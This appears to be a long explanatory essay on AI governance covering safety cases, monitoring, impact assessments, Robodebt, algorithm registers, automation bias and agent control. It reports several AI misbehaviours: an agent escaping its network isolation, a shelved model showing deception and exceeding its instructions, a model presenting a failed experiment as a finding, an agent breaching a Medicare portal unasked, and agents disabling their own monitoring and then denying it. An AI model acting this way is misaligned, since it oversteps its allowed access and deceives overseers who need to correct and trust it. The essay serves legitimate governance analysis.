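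Releasing a model in stages lets the company learn from a small group of users before exposing a large one, but a small group can miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million conversations. If employees have 200,000 conversations with it, the chance that they see at least one failure is about 18%. If the public then has 100 million conversations a day, the failure happens about 100 times a day. Some customers will also try to misuse the model, which employees have little reason to do.

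A safety case organises the evidence for such a review. OpenAI describes safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. The writer starts with a main claim, breaks it into narrower claims and supports each with evidence. For example, a developer might claim that a new model will do no serious damage if it works on the company's source code. The narrower claims could be that the model rarely attempts sabotage, that monitors catch nearly all attempts, and that engineers can reverse any change that gets through.

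Much of a reviewer's work is testing how these claims fit together. If two monitors each miss 5% of attempts and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25% of attempts get past both. But if the monitors run on the same underlying model and have the same blind spots, as many as 5% could, twenty times as many. The developer can't multiply the two percentages without showing that the monitors fail independently.

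An incident on 20 September shows the kind of evidence a safety case can use. According to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. The incident would count against claims that the isolation worked or that staff respond quickly, but would support the claim that monitoring detects escapes. OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though this doesn't reduce the time staff take to decide to give one.

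OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Aircraft engineers can draw on decades of records about how metal cracks, while AI developers may have to argue that a model is safe when nobody has seen its most important abilities before.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

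On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

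These two faults are worse together. If an agent deletes files without permission but reports the deletion, its user can restore them. If it doesn't report the deletion, the user may not find out until she needs the files.

The decision is good evidence that a company's own review can stop a product that already has a launch date. It is weaker evidence of how strict the review usually is, since outsiders hear much less about the models that passed. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, within two months. The company may well have fixed the faults by then, but confirming this would require comparing both models' results against the same standard.

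### What outside governance would add

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decision. All three belong to an organisation that earns money from releases. An outside evaluator would have less reason to hope that a model passes, provided the company couldn't choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

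Outside rules could also require a company to report the models it rejects. OpenAI confirmed the Astra decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. The state frontier laws require a report by the time a company releases a model, so a model it never releases may not need one, even if staff keep using it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document it published in May, applies to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

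Competition is a further reason, because a developer that shelves a model may lose customers to a rival with lower standards, much as the haulage company that kept its dispatchers lost business. A common minimum standard would reduce this competitive disadvantage. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI itself calls for stronger public institutions to carry out evaluations before deployment and support independent assessments.

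Outsiders have weaknesses too. They know less about the model, they may be slow, and a government can stop a release for political reasons or, as with Anthropic's Fable 5, without a published threshold. These weaknesses are a good argument against giving officials an open-ended veto over every release, but a much weaker one against letting an independent evaluator test the model and publish whether the company met its own standard.

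### Why a benchmark score doesn't settle fitness for a job

A hospital or office choosing among released models will probably look at benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scores anyone can compare. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them into an index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. But on software engineering, Fable scored 167 and Astra 164, so a company that chose the overall leader for programming would have picked the weaker model for that work.

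Epoch also tested models on its own work, including research planning and graphic design. Its staff graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met this standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

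Each percentage is the share of checklist items a model met, and Epoch would hand over the task only to a model that met all of them. An earlier round of the tests shows why 65% can still be a failure. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted the rest of the report would have drawn a false conclusion from that finding.

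A model's work can save time even if it fails the standard. If an employee needs ten hours for a task but only four to check and correct a model's draft, her employer gains six hours. If she needs nine hours to find a mistake like the one about the output limit, the gain is small, and if she misses it, the employer may be worse off. Another organisation cannot tell from an index or Epoch's percentage which of these outcomes to expect.

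Epoch's study is a limited guide for others because it covers one organisation's tasks, mostly research, and its graders applied their own standard. Models also improve quickly. Hong and colleagues had to drop a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually managed it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A deployer would do better to use the study's method than to rely on its scores. It could try a model on a sample of its own past cases and have experienced staff grade the results.

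### Assessing a fraud tool

A trial like this can be part of an impact assessment, which is a documented examination, usually done before a system is used, of whom the system may harm and how to prevent that harm. Some laws require an impact assessment, but an office can also do one voluntarily. For example, a hypothetical benefits office might do one when considering a fraud classifier.

The office first has to write down its purpose precisely enough to tell later whether the tool achieved it. "Fighting fraud" is too vague, but "stopping payments to invented identities without making honest claimants wait" specifies both a benefit and a harm to avoid.

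The next step is to consider the alternatives, including using no AI. The office could check bank accounts against other records, bring back face-to-face interviews for some claims, or check claims at random. It could also accept some fraud, if preventing it costs more than it saves. This step should come before the purchase, because someone who has already signed a contract for the software will find it hard to consider these options fairly.

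Then the office works out what the tool would do. Suppose it receives 100,000 claims a year and 1% are fraudulent. The tool catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones:

- Of the 1,000 fraudulent claims, it flags 900 and misses 100.
- Of the 99,000 honest claims, it wrongly flags 4,950.
- It flags 5,850 claims in total, and 900 ÷ 5,850 is about 15%.

Of the 5,850 claims the fraud-detection tool flags, 900 are fraudulent, so about 85% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. The tool handles about 95% of all claims correctly, which sounds accurate, but software that never flagged anyone would handle 99% correctly and catch no fraud. Comparing the tool with random checks is more useful. If staff checked 5,850 claims at random, they would find about 59 frauds instead of 900.

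At 20 minutes each, checking the flagged claims takes 1,950 hours, somewhat more than one full-time employee works in a year. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a flag does to the claimant. Say that each claim is worth £500, an hour of staff time costs £30, staff always recognise fraud when they check, and a three-week wait costs an honest claimant £100 in interest and late fees. The office then has these choices:

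| What happens after a flag | Fraud prevented | Cost of staff checks | Loss to honest claimants | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A check, with payment still on time | £450,000 | £58,500 | £0 | +£391,500 |
| A check, with a three-week wait | £450,000 | £58,500 | £495,000 | −£103,500 |
| Automatic refusal | £450,000 | £0 | £2,475,000 | −£2,025,000 |

The software and its error rates are the same in every row. The second option breaks even when the wait costs each honest claimant about £79, so the office would need to find out how a delay affects people. The comparison still somewhat favours the tool, because losing £100 does more harm to someone who can't buy food than to the treasury. It also leaves out the office's duty to give claimants reasons and a chance to reply.

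The assessors also need to know who the wrongly flagged people are. Perhaps 9,000 of the honest claimants have recently moved house, and the tool flags 20% of them, or 1,800 people. If it flags 3.5% of the other 90,000, or 3,150 people, the overall rate is still 5%, even though people who have just moved are nearly six times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The assessors can find this difference only if they think to check recent movers separately, so it helps to ask claimants and caseworkers which groups they think will have trouble.

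A fallback is what the office does when the tool breaks down or staff stop trusting it. For instance, the office could pay all claims under a certain amount and check the rest by hand, but this requires keeping some people who know how to check claims. If the office dismisses them all to pay for the software, it may be unable to go back to checking by hand.

Finally, the office should decide in advance when to withdraw the tool. It might stop using it if fewer than 10% of flags are correct for two months in a row, or if any group's rate of false flags is more than twice the average. The invented tool would already fail the second test because of its false flags on people who moved. It could also fail the first test if it scared off half the fraudsters, because it would then correctly flag 450 claims and wrongly flag 4,975, so only about 8% of flags would be correct. The managers might still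 want to keep it as a deterrent, but they would have to argue for that openly instead of quietly lowering the standard.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when a government ignores such questions. The software was far simpler than a modern classifier. The Department of Human Services compared the annual income in people's tax records with the income they reported each fortnight while on benefits. If a recipient didn't explain a discrepancy, the system could divide the annual figure by 26 and treat the result as their income in each fortnight.

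Averaging annual income across fortnights fails for anyone with irregular work. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose her job, and correctly report no income while on benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, so the system attributes A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. It then flags her for unreported income and calculates a debt, and she has to find old payslips to prove she doesn't owe it.

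The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published its *Report* in July 2023. It traced the scheme to a proposal by officials that the social services minister, Scott Morrison, took to Cabinet in 2015. Lawyers in his department had advised that averaging income in this way needed a change in the law, but Cabinet was told that none was needed. The commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. He rejected the finding.

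Officials failed to establish that the method was lawful or that it worked for people whose income varied, and they made the people accused of owing money do much of the checking. They also had no effective condition for withdrawing the scheme. From 2017, members of a review tribunal ruled against debts based on averaging. The department didn't appeal, which kept the rulings out of public view, and it continued to use the method on other people. It stopped only in November 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court.

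Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The royal commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

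Both sides of the debate about scope can cite Robodebt. General law stopped it, and a rule limited to machine learning would not have covered a program that divides by 26. But the courts took four years, and an honest assessment could have found the flaw in an afternoon by checking one casual worker's payslips. The case supports requiring assessments for consequential decisions, whether or not the software counts as AI.

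### Two school districts decide against AI

An organisation can also decide not to deploy a system. In September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on student use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026). New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. Developers had already released chatbots, but the districts still had to decide whether children should use them in class.

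The evidence on AI in education is also inconclusive. Stanford researchers reviewed 1,686 papers on the subject and found only 52, about 3%, that could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

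In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues describe an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than those without one, and students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers solved 127% more. In a later exam without AI, compared with students who had never had a chatbot, those who had used the ordinary one did 17% worse and those who had received hints did about as well. The experiment used GPT-4, so the sizes of these effects may be out of date. Still, it suggests that "Should schools use AI?" is too broad a question, because two versions of the same model had quite different effects.

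A ban on both versions avoids the harm from the first but gives up any benefit from the second. With so little evidence about young children, a temporary ban is defensible, especially since schools can introduce AI later. A district that adopted AI everywhere would be taking a larger risk on weak evidence. But a ban doesn't produce evidence by itself, and students can still use chatbots at home. If Los Angeles let some randomly chosen classes use a tutoring tool and compared their exam results with those of other classes, it would have a better basis for ending or extending its ban.

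### Paperwork and delay

Critics of assessments worry that staff will fill in the forms after managers have made the decision. This has happened even in an industry with long experience of safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years. They had turned the work into a "tickbox" exercise and missed the danger that a careful assessment should have found.

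Others may not do the work, or may not publish it. New York City has required employers to have some automated hiring tools checked for bias every year and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) looked at 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Many of the rest may not have used such a tool, but an outsider can't tell, because the law leaves employers so much room to decide whether it applies to them.

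Evidence also supports the complaint about delay. Impact assessments became common through environmental law, and the White House's Council on Environmental Quality (2020) found that American agencies took an average of four and a half years to complete a full environmental impact statement. Most of those statements concern roads, pipelines and similar projects, so an assessment of office software should take far less time. But the environmental statements show how a reasonable requirement can grow when agencies fear lawsuits over anything they leave out. OpenAI says that its stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases.

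Delaying the deployment of a useful system can also harm people. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 105,000 women, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) found that AI support raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand women and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. If a programme that screens 500,000 women a year waited an extra year to adopt an equally good system, it would miss about 700 more cancers at screening, some of which, though not all, would have been dangerous.

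The same trial also supports assessment. The hospitals knew the tool's benefit because they had compared it with ordinary practice on their own patients before relying on it everywhere. Another hospital could reuse much of that evidence and test only what differs locally, such as its scanners or its patients' ages.

Some of these problems have practical remedies. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline and page limits for environmental impact statements, and legislators could set much shorter ones for AI. An office could answer a one-page questionnaire about a chatbot that gives out opening hours and save the full procedure for consequential decisions. It is harder to prevent what happened in Robodebt and the Nimrod case, where people had reasons to doubt a system and carried on. A longer form wouldn't have helped them, but an assessor outside the project might have, if she could delay it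 and had to publish her reasons.

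## Transparency about systems in use and control over them

An organisation that has chosen an AI system still has to decide whom to tell about it and who can overrule it or switch it off. Transparency means giving people information about a system that they can use, and what they can use depends on who they are:

| Audience | What they need to know | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | That software influenced the decision, which facts it used, how to appeal | Correct a mistake, ask for a review, sue |
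| Public, including journalists and researchers | Which systems an organisation uses, for what, and how often they are wrong | Compare offices, question ministers, find others with the same complaint |
| Regulator | Test results, records and incidents, including confidential ones | Investigate, order changes, impose fines |
| Deployer | The product's limits, error rates and known faults | Refuse to buy it, add checks, stop using it |

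A document that serves one of these audiences may be useless to another. A hospital's IT department can act on a vendor's 60-page test report, but a patient mainly wants to know whether a doctor checked her discharge summary. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) similarly argues that public lists of algorithms can't provide meaningful accountability unless it is clear who will read them and what those readers need.

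Control is people's ability to limit, correct, stop and reverse a system's actions. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI agent to answer letters. The office limits the agent by giving it no access to the payment system. A caseworker corrects it by rewriting a letter, and an engineer stops it by shutting it down. But if the agent has already told 400 people that their benefits will end, shutting it down does not reverse that, and staff have to contact all 400.

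Transparency and control can exist without each other. An office could publish its fraud tool's code and error rates without giving flagged claimants a way to appeal. The British benefits department is closer to having control without transparency. It can retrain or withdraw its fraud model at any time, but much of the public record about the model's data is blacked out.

### New York City's hiring law

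New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, is one of the best-studied disclosure rules. It requires yearly bias audits of software used in hiring and promotion, and it requires employers to notify candidates.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software without breaking this law.

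For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found published audits from only 18 employers, notices to candidates from 13, and both from 11.

The law leaves employers discretion because its definition covers a program's score only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

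The published audits also probably make the market look better than it is. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who work in auditing said that many of the tools on sale, perhaps most, fail that test, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, because it is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so two audits may not be comparable.

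New York State's Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, later examined how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results, published in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff called the enforcement system "ineffective". Enforcement depends on complaints, but 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems.

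The law therefore worked badly even when employers published something. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, such as training staff to handle complaints and asking employers to demonstrate their tools. Those changes should help, but they leave employers free to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. A law that applies more broadly, like Colorado's, would give them less room to do so.

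### Public registers of algorithms

A register is a public list in which a government describes the AI systems or algorithms it uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki published two of the earliest in 2020. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18% of countries require their governments to disclose these systems, the lowest score of any indicator in the index.

Most registers offer little to people affected by the systems they list. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Every register in the study gives a system's name and the organisation responsible for it, but only the American one covers how people can appeal, and only the American and Dutch ones cover risks. A register that covers more topics can still have incomplete records. On average, American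 records had information on 54.9% of the topics their register covers. Argentina's records were complete, but covered only five topics.

Governments also choose which systems to leave out of their registers. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews earlier research on European registers, which found that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers mostly listed uncontroversial systems and excluded welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. More than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5% of the Dutch entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. But filling in the form made Dutch civil servants think about whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was. The paper concludes from this research that registers work better as internal discipline than as a means of public scrutiny.

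The US federal AI inventory shows that a register can lose information as it grows. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, matched entries that described the same systems in different years. The inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. Agencies classify their own systems, and they have to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals only for systems in use that they class as "high-impact". Of 272 matched systems that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were no longer in the top category a year later. Agencies moved 28 of these straight to "not high-impact", a change that requires no explanation, and they gave none for 18 of them.

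Some of the changes may be correct, since an agency can learn that a tool matters less than it thought. But the classifications are inconsistent. PATTERN, a program that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

Agencies also overwrote earlier answers. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including patients' race, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left those questions blank. The inventory no longer includes a question about whether a system can act without direct human involvement. In 2024 the answer was "no" for more than 60% of entries. Das and colleagues recommend keeping every version of a record and requiring a reason for each reclassification. Both seem to require much less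 work than reconstructing the history afterwards.

In a 2026 audit follow-up, DiNapoli's office found that New York City still had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools and no formal process for public concerns, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city relies on agencies to report their own tools. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will evaluate tools and handle complaints, was due by June, but by early September the city had budgeted for six positions and announced little else.

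### Why reviewers defer to software

Organisations often respond to worries about AI by promising that a person will make the final decision. This promise means little if the person nearly always agrees with the software.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes several experiments on it. Skitka and colleagues (1999) found that people doing flight tasks followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Green and Chen (2019) gave participants files on defendants awaiting trial, sometimes with a computer-generated risk score. In some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in participants' decisions, because they started from the number and adjusted too little. Dermatologists also became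 less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

Checking also feels like wasted effort when a system is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people making judgments with an AI's help, concludes that it is hard to help people judge when they know the AI is usually, but not always, correct.

A more recent experiment complicates this picture. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. They rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases, while one group followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%.

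The difference may come from the order of events. This experiment tested whether people switched their answers after seeing the advice, so they already had an opinion to defend, whereas a benefits reviewer usually sees the score before she has read the file. The experiment also measured only one kind of automation bias, accepting wrong information, and not the failure to notice something the software missed. It suggests that having reviewers record their own view before they see the score would be a simple improvement, but it doesn't show that reviewers in offices are sceptical. It also shows that a reviewer who often overrules software isn't necessarily a good one.

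### Two minutes for each case

A reviewer needs enough time to examine a case, information beyond the score, and the authority to overrule the software without being punished. The EU's AI Act calls for people who oversee high-risk systems to stay aware of automation bias, but a reviewer who is aware of it still needs enough time to examine the case.

Suppose the reviewer at the benefits office with the hypothetical fraud tool has two minutes for each flagged claim, so she handles 210 claims in a seven-hour day. About 85% of the tool's flags are wrong, so around 178 of these claimants are honest. Comparing a claimant's bank details with other records takes 20 minutes, so she can't do it. She can read the summary on her screen, which the same software may have written, and look for obvious errors.

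The office might also require her to write a reason whenever she overrules the software but not when she agrees with it. If each reason takes three minutes, she would spend almost nine hours writing to clear the 178 honest claimants, which is longer than her working day. She has formal authority to overrule the software but lacks the time to do it often enough to matter.

At 20 minutes a claim, she could check only 21 a day, and the office would need nine more reviewers for the rest. At the £30 an hour assumed earlier, they would cost £1,890 a day. If the office would otherwise pay the other 189 claims unchecked, these reviewers would stop about 29 frauds worth £500 each, or £14,500 a day, so thorough review would easily pay for itself in this example. An office that couldn't hire them could have the tool flag fewer claims and pay the others on time.

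Managers can test whether review works by mixing in claims they know are honest and counting how many the reviewer clears. If she clears only 5% of them, the office's decisions are effectively automated, even though they carry a person's name.

Federal agencies seldom report even basic preparation. Das and colleagues found that agencies reported having established sufficient, regular operator training for only 18.1% of the high-impact systems for which they had to answer the question. The Justice Department answered that training was in progress in every entry, and Veterans Affairs left the answer blank in every entry.

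### The Medicare portal breach

When an AI agent takes thousands of steps an hour, no reviewer can approve each one. People instead have to control what the agent can access, notice when it goes wrong, and be able to stop it.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs got into parts of a Medicare statistics portal that the government says were not public. It seems nobody had asked it to break in. OpenAI told the Australian government by email that the model had used the portal's public reporting interface to make the server run instructions, without a private account or password. The company says the model obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, but investigators had not confirmed this by 24 September, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare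 Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor the government had found evidence that the model accessed personal records.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) draws on OpenAI's account and press reports for this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gets into the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face break-in |
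| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September | Staff read the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security agency |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI was unaware of the breach for about two months of the 84 days before the email, and spent nearly four weeks investigating it. The company says it wanted to give a detailed account and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

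A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If OpenAI had been required to notify the agency within 72 hours of discovering the breach, the agency would have known in August instead of September, but still two months after the event. Catching the breach in June would have required better monitoring of the model's activity. A deadline works better if it allows a short first notice with details to follow, as European data protection law does. Otherwise a company has a legitimate reason to wait until it understands what happened.

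Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on officials' emails and texts, describes delays within the Australian government too. A company that finds a breach needs to know whom to call, and the person who answers needs to know what to do next. Governments could publish an emergency contact at very little cost.

The breach also shows that an agent needs technical limits even when its task is harmless. The Anthropic models that broke into real systems during tests had been told to attack something, whereas the model in this breach was looking up health spending. An organisation that wants an agent only to read public web pages has to restrict what the agent can send to them.

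### Protecting the monitors and stopping an agent

Monitoring can fail if an agent can change it. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

An agent should never have access to the systems that monitor it, however broad its other access is. Its account of what it did can't replace a log it can't edit. Both rules also apply to an agent that orders supplies for a hospital.

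OpenAI's central halt, which stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, is now part of a larger procedure. Jobs also stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, 日本時事新聞 reports. For other alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false before the process stops, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In the escape of 20 September, the job ran for two and a half hours after a person began investigating, so a 30-minute limit would have ended it about two hours sooner.

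A time limit is probably more important than the switch's speed, because people hesitate to stop expensive work on uncertain evidence. The limit makes stopping the default. But the halt depends on someone or something noticing a problem, so a 35-second switch would have made no difference to the Medicare breach during the two months OpenAI didn't know about it.

Stopping an agent is only one part of controlling it. An agent that sends ten requests a second can send another 350 in 35 seconds, and halting it doesn't recall any of them or delete files it has copied elsewhere. An organisation has to prepare to undo an agent's actions, for instance by keeping backups or holding large payments for a day. OpenAI's halt for research jobs doesn't help a company whose own agent is emailing its customers, so that company needs its own off switch and staff who can take over the work.

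Outsiders know about the halt mainly because OpenAI described it, so it is an example of control with limited transparency. A regulator could improve transparency by watching a drill, without publishing how the mechanism works.

### Unread notices, secrecy, blame and cost

Critics of disclosure rules say that nobody reads the results, and the New York study partly supports them. The students often clicked through well over a dozen pages without finding an audit or notice, and none of the published audits had enough information to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

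However, a disclosure doesn't need many readers if the right ones can use it. Das and colleagues found the missing Veterans Affairs answers by comparing public files that few veterans will open. Journalists, lawyers and patient groups can do the same and tell the people affected. Someone who receives a notice about a decision in her own case also has a reason to read it. The objection therefore applies much more to long documents addressed to everyone than to a rejection letter that names the software and explains how to appeal.

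Security and trade secrets can justify withholding details from the public, but seldom from a regulator. The EU's planned database of high-risk systems will have a non-public section for those used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. That is reasonable for a method of detecting forged passports, but it also hides some of the systems with the greatest power over people. An organisation should at least have to say when it is withholding an answer. Das and colleagues ask that public files distinguish withheld answers from questions the agency didn't answer. In the federal inventory, a reader may see only an empty cell and be unable to tell which it is.

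Human oversight can also shift blame to the reviewer. Das and colleagues describe federal entries that name a possible error and then assign it to "authorized and trained personnel", as if that were enough. If the reviewer who has two minutes per case approves a wrongful refusal, the file will show that she made the decision, although her manager set the time limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses a test called tracing, which assigns responsibility to a person who understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. The manager clearly passes that test, while the reviewer barely does. Recording the time allowed for each case would make the manager's role visible, and the manager should have to answer for the limit.

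Cost is a good reason to limit the most demanding duties to consequential decisions and capable agents, but not to avoid a register. If each of the 3,611 federal entries took four hours, the inventory would take about 14,400 hours, or roughly a year's work for eight full-time employees across the entire government. Careful human review costs far more. An office that says it can't afford that review should count the expense when deciding whether to use the software, instead of promising a review its staff have no time to do.

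### Measures that serve both kinds of risk

Some of these measures help with both catastrophic and everyday risks. Strict permissions limit both a frontier model that writes its developer's code and an agent that orders drugs for a hospital. Logs that the system can't edit, quick incident reports and a tested way to stop the system are useful in both cases. OpenAI itself proposed similarly broad rules for cyber-security in October, asking governments to require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control.

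An inventory of systems in use also serves both purposes, if it is detailed enough. In 2025, 37 of 45 federal agencies named Microsoft Copilot in a separate file on commercial AI, but that file doesn't describe individual uses. If researchers found that such an assistant leaked data or gave dangerously wrong answers, officials would know which agencies had it but not which decisions it had affected. They would need a record of individual uses both to contain an attack that spread through the assistant and to find a claimant harmed by its errors.

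Other measures serve only one purpose. Telling a job applicant that software ranked her doesn't help prevent a catastrophe, and she gains nothing from a halt on training runs. A fraud classifier that only produces scores can't break into a portal, so its operator needs a good appeals process more than a 35-second switch.
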